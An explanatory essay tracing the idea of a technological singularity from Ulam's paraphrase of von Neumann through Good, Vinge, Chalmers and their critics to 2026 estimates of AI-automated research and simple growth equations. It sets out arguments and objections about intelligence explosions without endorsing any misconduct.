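# Von Neumann's singularity and the prospect of an AI intelligence explosion

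## Von Neumann's remark and what "singularity" came to mean

In discussions of the future, a singularity is a point after which life as people know it could not continue, or after which nobody could usefully predict events. The word comes from mathematics, and its use in this sense goes back to a remark that a fellow mathematician attributed to John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American who helped found modern computing. Since the 1990s, writers have mostly tied the word to a narrower idea, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become so good at improving AI that years of advances arrive within months or less. That idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. Both ideas were speculative for decades, but by 2026 AI companies were using their models to write much of their code and run many of their experiments, so whether AI progress can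 speed itself up has become partly an empirical question.

### One sentence by Stanislaw Ulam

Von Neumann's remark survives in a single sentence of Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician, had been friends with von Neumann for 25 years when von Neumann died in February 1957, and had worked with him at Los Alamos, the wartime atomic bomb laboratory. Ulam recalls one conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster and changing the way people live. To Ulam, this gave the appearance that humanity was nearing an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

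Ulam does not date the conversation or name the people who took part. He also does not put this sentence in quotation marks, though he does quote the one just before it, in which von Neumann worries that humanity may lose interest in abstract science. So Ulam quoted his friend where he felt able to, and here he summarized. Von Neumann may well have used the word "singularity", since it would come easily to one mathematician talking to another. But no known text of his uses it this way, and some of the phrasing looks like Ulam's own. The phrase "history of the race" appears again 34 pages later, in Ulam's account of von Neumann's views on nuclear energy.

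Ulam's first draft already contained the singularity sentence, so it was at least not a late embellishment. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) survive in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was director. Ulam sent Oppenheimer the draft, written in haste to meet a deadline, on December 30, 1957, and asked what he should leave out or add. Oppenheimer answered ten days later that he "would not change a word". Ulam later revised much of the wording elsewhere, but the sentence was printed as he had drafted it. He therefore wrote it within eleven months of von Neumann's death, but nobody knows how long after the conversation.

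Later writers have often presented the paraphrase as a quotation. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points to a Forbes article that printed a trimmed version as von Neumann's own words and dated it 1958, the year after he died. The trimmed version omits the opening words about a conversation, so a friend's summary of a discussion reads like a considered forecast.

The sentence is about technology in general and the way people live. It doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date, and Ulam hedges it by writing only of an "appearance" of approaching something. If von Neumann had one technology in mind, the best guess from the same article is nuclear energy rather than the computer. Ulam reports von Neumann's strong belief that nuclear energy would change society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery.

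### What the word means in mathematics

A singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. A quantity that changes over time can also have a singularity at a particular date. If it follows 1/(10 − t), with t in years, it reaches 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and it passes every finite number before year ten. An exponential curve has no singularity, because something that doubles every year becomes enormous but still has a finite value on any given date.

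"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. It is one of three kinds of isolated singularity. A removable singularity can be eliminated by assigning the function a suitable value at that point. For example, (sin z)/z is undefined at z = 0, but setting it to 1 there removes the singularity. At a pole, such as that of 1/z at z = 0, the function goes to infinity from every direction. An essential singularity is an isolated singularity that is neither removable nor a pole. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches zero along the positive real numbers, the function grows without bound; along the negative real numbers, it shrinks to zero; and along the imaginary axis, it circles zero at a constant distance, faster and faster. Émile Picard proved that in any neighborhood of an essential singularity, however small, the function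 takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

Taken literally, an "essential singularity in history" would be a point near which almost anything can happen, depending on how one approaches it, rather than runaway growth. But "essential" may just mean "real" or "fundamental", in which case the phrase means "a true break". Ulam does not say which he meant. His next page offers a small hint, where he borrows another term from the same branch of mathematics and writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region in which it is known, using only its behavior inside that region, and it cannot pass through a singularity. Together, the two terms could describe a forecaster who extends the past forward until he reaches a point where the method fails. Ulam does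 not connect them, so this is only a plausible reading.

### What von Neumann wrote himself

The closest thing to the remark in von Neumann's own writing is his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which he argued that the industrial revolution was running into a limit, the size of the earth. For two centuries technology had supplied more energy, better control and faster communication. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of most affairs, so faster machinery did less to shorten operations than to spread them over larger areas. This expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the 1950s there was little space left for it: "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room". He expected the crisis to go beyond all earlier patterns by 1980.

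Parts of the essay closely resemble Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann wrote that technological evolution was still accelerating, and he foresaw energy as free as air, far-reaching automation and deliberate control of the climate. He thought it hopeless to ban the dangerous technologies and keep the useful ones, because the same techniques were both useful and dangerous ("For progress there is no cure"). He also thought that people could not predict how technology would transform politics and society, and that most first guesses were wrong.

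The differences matter as much. The word "singularity" does not appear. The trouble comes from acceleration on a finite planet, not from a curve that rises to infinity. Human affairs also continue, since the species has faced such tests before and seems, he wrote, to have "a congenital ability to come through". Computers appear as tools for scientific calculation, accounting, planning and factory control. Von Neumann knew how fast they were improving, but he did not conclude that they would take over the work of invention. In a talk on atomic defense, he estimated that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in a decade.

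Von Neumann wrote about machines that build machines in another part of his work, the theory of automata, meaning mechanisms that operate by fixed rules. *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he read in Pasadena in September 1948, begins with a puzzle. A machine that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of its product, plus the equipment to interpret and carry out that description. It should therefore be more complicated than the thing it builds, and in any line of machines building machines, each should be simpler than the one before. Yet living things copy themselves without loss, and complicated organisms have evolved from simpler ones.

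He answered with a theoretical machine built from about a dozen kinds of elementary parts, which float in large numbers in a reservoir. Automaton A can assemble any automaton from these parts if it is given an instruction describing it. Automaton B copies instructions. A controller, C, has A build what the instruction describes, has B copy the instruction, places the copy inside the new machine and releases it. The design depends on using the instruction in two ways, as orders for A to follow and as text for B to copy. If the instruction inserted into the machine describes A, B and C joined together, the machine builds a second A, B and C and gives them a copy of the instruction, so the offspring can do the same. This is not circular, because the joined machine is fully specified before anyone writes its description.

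The design also allows for change. If the instruction describes an extra automaton, F, the parent builds F as well as a copy of itself. An accidental change to the F part of the instruction passes to later generations without stopping reproduction, as a non-lethal mutation does in an organism. Von Neumann concluded that complication is "degenerative" only below a certain minimum level, and that above it automata can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". He returned to the point in a lecture at the University of Illinois, which the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* dates to December 1949, saying that above a critical size "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive".

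That last quotation is taken secondhand from Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, and it describes something that partly resembles an intelligence explosion. In the lecture, the complexity of successive generations of automata explodes, but von Neumann does not say how fast. Nor do his machines study and improve their own design; in the scheme he published, novelty comes from accidents. He also conceded that nobody had clearly formulated the concept of "complication". Historians disagree somewhat about his purpose. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he wanted a logical theory of life that would identify the minimum complexity at which evolution can begin. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted complex automata that could solve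 practical problems, with reproduction and evolution as the means. Neither purpose has any documented link to the conversation that Ulam reported.

Zhang and colleagues apply the threshold to language models, the kind of AI behind present chatbots. They argue that a system needs a sufficiently complete and usable description of itself to keep improving itself without outside help, and they judge that current models have only a partial one. They acknowledge that this is an analogy. They have no scale of complexity for placing a language model above or below the threshold.

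### From fast technology to superhuman machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing, whose theory of computing machines von Neumann had used as a model, was by then writing about machines that would overtake people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, an essay published only after his death, Turing (1951) proposed machines that would store memories, index their experiences and learn from teachers, with an element of randomness. He thought that education might in time take such machines beyond the "feeble powers" of human beings.

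Good added machine design to the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He declined to guess the principles on which those later machines would work.

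Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined Ulam's word to Good's idea. In *Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. These might be computers, large computer networks, people closely coupled to computers, or people enhanced through biology. Once such minds drove progress, it would go much faster, and they would create still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge compared this to the evolution of humans, who can test changes in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection tests them in the world. Minds that ran these tests faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans left other animals.

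Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and correctly introduced it as a paraphrase, though on the next line he credited von Neumann with using the word. He thought von Neumann had in mind "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essential part. Without it, there would be only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He kept the word because it described a limit on foresight, a point where "our old models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had met it first, as "an opaque wall across the future" that used to stand millions of years away and now stood close. Vinge also called the process an "exponential runaway", but an exponential function has no singularity, so he cannot have meant the word in its strict mathematical sense.

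The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued from long-term trends, above all the falling price of computation, which he traced over a century through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. He described the singularity as a period of extremely rapid change that permanently transforms human life, and estimated its timing by extrapolating these trends. Kurzweil treats superhuman machines as one result of a general acceleration that has been under way for a very long time, whereas Vinge treats them as the cause of the break.

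The word has acquired at least three meanings, and arguments about "the singularity" often go wrong because people switch between them. The first is accelerating change, in which technology advances faster and faster and alters how people live. Ulam's sentence describes this, and Kurzweil's forecasts are based on it. The second is a limit to prediction, a date beyond which existing ways of forecasting are useless, as in Vinge's opaque wall. The third is Good's idea of an intelligence explosion driven by machines that improve machines.

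Each can occur without the others. The decades after 1955 brought fast technological change but no machine-driven explosion. Prediction can fail without much acceleration; von Neumann thought even modest technological changes transform politics in ways nobody foresees. And an explosion could be predictable in outline, since an equation with a singularity gives the exact date of the blow-up. Evidence for one meaning is therefore weak evidence for the others. A century of cheaper computing supports the claim that change has been rapid, but whether AI systems can drive their own improvement depends on how people build them and which parts of the work the systems can do.

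### How an AI model is made

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To build one, developers first gather huge quantities of text, computer code, images and other material. They filter out what is useless or harmful, and increasingly add material that earlier models generated.

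The next stage is pretraining. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the fragment that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The pretraining loss is the average penalty for poor predictions, so a lower loss means better prediction. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text.

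Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks that people, other models or automatic tests grade. Further training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Programming and mathematics suit this method because a computer can check the result. The company then deploys the finished model, running it for customers and its own staff.

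All of these stages involve a great deal of experimentation. A full training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers first test new network designs, data mixtures and training methods on small models, then carry forward what seems likely to work at full size. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work into two broad kinds. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

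AI can take part in nearly every stage of this process. Models write and review code, produce and filter training data, grade other models' answers, run experiments and look for the cause when a training run crashes. According to Anthropic, the weakest area is judgment, as Claude can work out the method when people supply the goal but is much worse at choosing goals. Once deployed, the finished model helps to build its successor, which completes the feedback loop. The time between a model and the improved model it helps to build is called the generation time, and it limits how quickly any feedback can compound.

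All of this runs on computing power, or "compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of it. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including those that do research. The same chips can largely do all three jobs, so a company that sets a thousand AI agents to work on research has fewer chips left for testing the agents' ideas.

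Better methods can substitute for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a new technique reaches last year's level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. As a simple illustration, they use the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. This figure measures progress toward one old and modest target. They note that a fuller measure would include what models can do in practice and would allow for methods whose benefit depends on scale.

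Efficiency makes a feedback loop possible even with a fixed amount of hardware. Greater efficiency gives a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model finds more improvements in method, which raise efficiency again. The central question about an intelligence explosion is how strong this loop is in reality.

### Four claims that people run together

The weakest claim about this loop is that AI helps to build AI. That is plainly true in 2026, and on a generous reading it has been true for many years, since engineers have long used computers to design chips. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes much confusion because some writers use it for this weak claim and others reserve it for something far stronger. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic used it only for a system that can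 design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and added that no such system existed yet. Scientific American, reporting on Anthropic's document, softened the condition to "little human input".

Self-improvement can also be defined by kind. Zhang and colleagues, following an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, call it weak when a system gets better at tasks within a fixed method, and strong when the system improves its ability to improve. The broad usage is the most practical. It defines recursive self-improvement as AI contributing to more capable AI, which then contributes more, whether or not people still do part of the work. Under that definition, the existence of recursive self-improvement says very little about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

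The claim that AI makes progress faster is stronger than the claim that it helps, because some other step may hold everything up. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half. AI that writes code ten times faster shortens the project by 45 percent, and AI that writes it instantly shortens it by only 50 percent, because it does not speed up the experiments. Waiting for them is then the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole project. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and each of the three kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks.

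A still stronger claim is that the speed-up sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the point when AI systems are enough to make AI progress go faster and faster without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. The condition about inputs matters because AI companies have been rapidly adding staff, money and hardware, and progress could accelerate for that reason alone. A speed-up that does come from AI may still not last. If AI doubles every researcher's output, progress may run twice as fast for a while and then slow again, because the easy discoveries are made first and each further improvement takes more effort. For the same reason, even complete automation of research would not guarantee acceleration.

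The strongest claim is that the acceleration amounts to an explosion, but writers disagree about what that means. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Others mean that AI compresses years of progress into months.

Accelerating progress reaches infinity in a finite time only if the doublings shorten quickly enough. If successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth taking 12/n months, each is faster than the last, but their total time grows without limit, so efficiency is finite on every date. If each doubling instead takes three-quarters as long as the last (12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on), infinitely many fit into 48 months, and efficiency reaches infinity. Physical limits would stop any real technology from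 following this second sequence to the end, so an equation that gives infinity is best read as a sign that growth becomes very fast before the equation stops applying.

The looser meaning is for that reason more useful, and it is what "intelligence explosion" means wherever an author does not specify infinite growth. It blurs the order of the claims a little. A single large jump, say to ten times the earlier pace for six months, would pack five years of progress into half a year and then might fade without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then run into a bottleneck. Self-sustaining acceleration could also be so gentle that nobody would call it an explosion. If the generation time is long and each generation is only slightly better at research than the last, the compounding might take decades to show.

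## The argument that machines could design better machines

Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about the brain, because Good thought people would need to understand human thought better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. He guessed that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments about AI, Good had already described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in 1959.

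An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Written out in full, his argument needs five premises:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses them.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine can design a still better one, and so on.
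5. The improvements do not shrink away as the process continues.

The conclusion is that machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind. Good takes the first premise as his starting point and states the second and third. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the repetition in premise 4 is only implicit in Good's text. Premise 5 does not appear, and Good writes only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

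The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the reasoning for premise 4 in *The Singularity* (2010). If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as a more intelligent machine is also a better designer.

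This reasoning does not establish how much better each machine will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent, which designs one 5 percent more intelligent than itself, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, so the first four premises always hold, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. If every generation adds 10 percent instead, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. The two cases differ only in whether premise 5 holds, and that is the one premise that Good does not argue for.

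Good also leaves out the generation time. At ten years each, those 49 generations would take almost five centuries.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers wanted to state the argument precisely enough that a critic would have to say which step was wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that.

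A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include war, a shortage of energy or money, a law against the research, and reluctance among people or machines. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if it covered anything that prevented an explosion, the argument would amount only to the claim that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for example, do not count as a defeater, because they would make one of the premises false.

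The time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could come true through steady progress, without an explosion. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate design should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people get to AI. Some methods cannot go past the human level just by being done better. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, and copying a brain more accurately only brings the copy closer to the original. Other methods, which Chalmers calls extendible, can go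 further. If AI comes from machine learning, for example, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Current AI comes from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument needs the same premise but leaves it unstated. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption and says that denying it may be the most promising way to resist the argument. He also shows that a weaker form would be enough. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, rather than for every possible mind or without limit.

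His positive case for the thesis begins with humans, among whom, he writes, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. Turing came up with the computer, and an average person would have produced nothing of the kind. He adds that speed could make up for some diminishing returns in intelligence. An early article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which AI designers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. The example also assumes that only the designers' thinking takes time, but chip factories take years to build however fast anyone thinks.

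Chalmers believes that several cognitive capacities would probably explode unless something intervened. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people may choose not to build such systems or may prevent others from building them. Most critics have looked for weaknesses elsewhere in the argument.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, objected to the idea that intelligence is something a machine can simply have more of. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

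Chollet's most technical argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where, unlike in ours, the past is no guide to the future.

He illustrates this with methods for predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works well only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. Given enough flips, its estimate approaches the coin's true bias, whatever that is. But if the coin repeatedly lands heads, tails, tails, the estimate settles at one third, while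 a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip. So in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, even if no single number measures by how much.

Chollet also argues that every known intelligence is specialized, so a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for long. Yudkowsky answers that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the moon, for which evolution did not prepare them. Chollet then cites children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal human abilities. He takes this to show that intelligence depends on its surroundings, so nobody can raise it without limit inside one brain. Yudkowsky thinks it shows only that human brains evolved to rely on a culture that was always there. His counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and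 became far better than any human. AlphaGo Zero did learn without inherited culture, but Go is well suited to this because it has exact rules and a computer can tell who won.

Chalmers has a better answer to the main objection, which is to drop the word "intelligence". The argument works for any capacity that helps create systems with more of that capacity. Programming is the obvious candidate. People may be able to build systems that program better than they do, and those systems may build better programmers in turn. It is unclear which other abilities would improve along with programming. Scientific reasoning might, while wisdom or skill at negotiation might improve much less. So Chollet's objection does not rule out an explosion, but it is a reason to think one could be narrower than the phrase "superhuman intelligence" implies.

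Chollet's later work treats generality as real. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the ability to generalize to new tasks from a few examples "a core aspect of intelligence", and they run a competition that measures it. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent on their private test. In a 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East, Chollet said that a human is "generally intelligent" and can work out an unfamiliar game on the fly, which is hard to reconcile with his 2017 claim. But his tests measure how well a system learns new puzzles, and a system could be good at that without being good at designing AI.

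### Whether the improvements shrink

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes premise 5. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that growth would then be fast enough for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, and the ones that remain are deeper and shrewder. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research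 by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find seems right, but it leaves out the growth in research effort. His best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, but the doublings continued because the industry did far more research. In an AI feedback loop, better AI would supply the extra research by providing more and better researchers. The improvements shrink only if ideas get harder to find faster than the research effort grows. Economists call the balance between the two the returns to research, and researchers have tried to measure it for AI.

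Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes the arguments others have given for premise 5. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Thorstad notes that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not invent the computer.

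Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggested several ways AI might improve very quickly. Developers could simplify an emulated brain so that it runs faster, train a system on far more text, or give it better hardware. Thorstad agrees that all of these could bring quick gains at first, but sees no reason to expect the gains to continue. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that this is possible, but says Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. If no single insight is enough, an explosion needs a long series of them, each arriving before the gains from the last have run out.

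Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure improvement. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a player who gains 400 points every decade multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade. Chalmers had already conceded that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, so neither side can settle the matter by choosing a scale. The relevant measure is how much each new system speeds up the work of building the next one, which can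 be measured in months.

The intelligence explosion Thorstad argues against is also an extreme one, in which sustained growth ends with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Several years of AI progress packed into a few months might go no further than that, so his case against this smaller kind of explosion is much weaker.

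### Whether one machine could do it alone

The economist Robin Hanson has a different objection, that the argument expects too much of one machine. He and Yudkowsky began debating this in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, recounts that Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". Within weeks or even hours, one AI system would improve itself until it was far smarter than anything else in existence. Both men called this "foom".

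Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". In his view, progress comes from very many people and firms who each make small improvements and buy or copy those of others, so a project that relied on itself could not outrun everyone else combined. According to Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), foom would require a system to find a way of improving itself that was far faster than any earlier method, worked across a very wide range of tasks, and kept working through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Any one of these would be unusual, and foom needs all three at once.

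This is a strong argument against a lone runaway machine, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because Good's premises don't require the improvements to stay in one place. If many companies use AI to build better AI and learn from one another, progress could speed up for all of them without any one pulling far ahead. Hanson's picture matters more for who would hold power after an explosion than for whether one would happen. It affects how fast an explosion would happen only where progress depends on slower parts of the economy, such as chip factories and power plants.

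In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence was never a property of individuals. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence as new forms of social organization. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions manage things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not know what the accounts did for the wider economy.

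Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside current models. In an earlier study, members of the group examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often took the form of a debate among several points of view, with questions and corrections, although nobody had trained the models to do this. When the researchers encouraged the conversational style, the models did better on hard problems. Evans and colleagues conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and AI agents, growing "like a city", and that fear of a single supreme mind leads to policies against something that may never exist.

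This exposes a gap in Good's argument. His definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs an advanced machine. A machine could outdo every individual scientist and still be a worse designer than the whole research community that built it, in which case premise 3 fails. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in 2017 that it makes little difference whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, if from the outside it behaves like a single agent with goals. This allows a group of AIs to count as one "machine", but the gap remains unless the group amounts to a research community of its own.

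Evans and colleagues also write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", meaning that AI agents and mixed teams of people and AI are already common. They give no measure of how fast AI is progressing, so their claim is about a new kind of organization, not years of advances arriving within months.

### Copies instead of a supermind

The recent version of the argument requires only a machine as good as a human AI researcher, not one better than any human. A new researcher takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and run as many times as the available chips allow.

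Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many copies that would be. They count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI alone, they calculate, has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (ten trillion) a day. For a researcher's daily output, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens (half a million) in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the workforce:

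10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, or a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate rests on large assumptions. The main one, which is explicit, is that an AI system with expert-level research skills would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The estimate's range does not account for this, because it reflects only uncertainty about how many tokens make up a day's work. If an expert-level system cost 100 times as much to run, the 20 million would fall to 200,000. The calculation also gives all of the company's inference compute to research, leaving none for paying customers. If research got only a tenth of the compute, the 200,000 would fall to 20,000. The figure of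 half a million tokens for a day's work is also doubtful, because it is what a model wrote while attempting a day-long task, and that output may not be worth a day of an expert's work. The figure of 20 million is therefore very uncertain, but it is safer to conclude that the workforce would be far larger than today's, since even 20,000 tireless experts would outnumber the research staff of any AI company.

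But research would not necessarily speed up in proportion to the number of copies. If 20 million AI researchers had to share the experimental compute that 2,000 people use now, each would get one ten-thousandth as much. Copies of one model may also keep producing the same ideas. Some experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. A big training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers do not make it finish sooner. Any task that still needs a person would be another bottleneck.

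Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of these frictions. To show why the speed-up could still be large, they ask the reader to imagine the reverse: if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically. That is probably true, but adding researchers would not have an equal and opposite effect if everything else stayed fixed. A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its staff leaves most of its equipment idle, while one that hires ten times as many people soon has researchers waiting to use the equipment.

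The number of researchers also doesn't measure their quality. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Similarly, Ord notes that many mathematical models of this feedback treat progress as a fall in the cost of running AI workers, so they describe a "labour explosion", with more and more workers of the same ability. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

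The copies could also increase their own numbers by improving the software so that each copy needs less compute. Chan and colleagues calculate that if research were fully automated, efficiency gains even at today's pace would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether the next hundredfold increase would be faster or slower than the first depends on Good's fifth premise, which both the old and recent versions of the argument require.

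## What equations of self-improvement predict

Good's argument fails if each improvement is enough smaller than the last. Economists have turned that condition into a question about one number. Let A be some measure of how good AI is. In the simplest model, the speed at which A rises depends only on the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is how fast A is rising at a given moment, and k sets the general pace. The exponent p describes how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. Doubling A raises the rate by 41 percent at p = 0.5 and by 183 percent at p = 1.5.

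Small differences in p lead to very different futures. The table shows A over time from a starting value of 1, with k set at 0.5 a year.

| p | A after 2 years | A after 10 years | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | Exponential: every doubling takes the same time |
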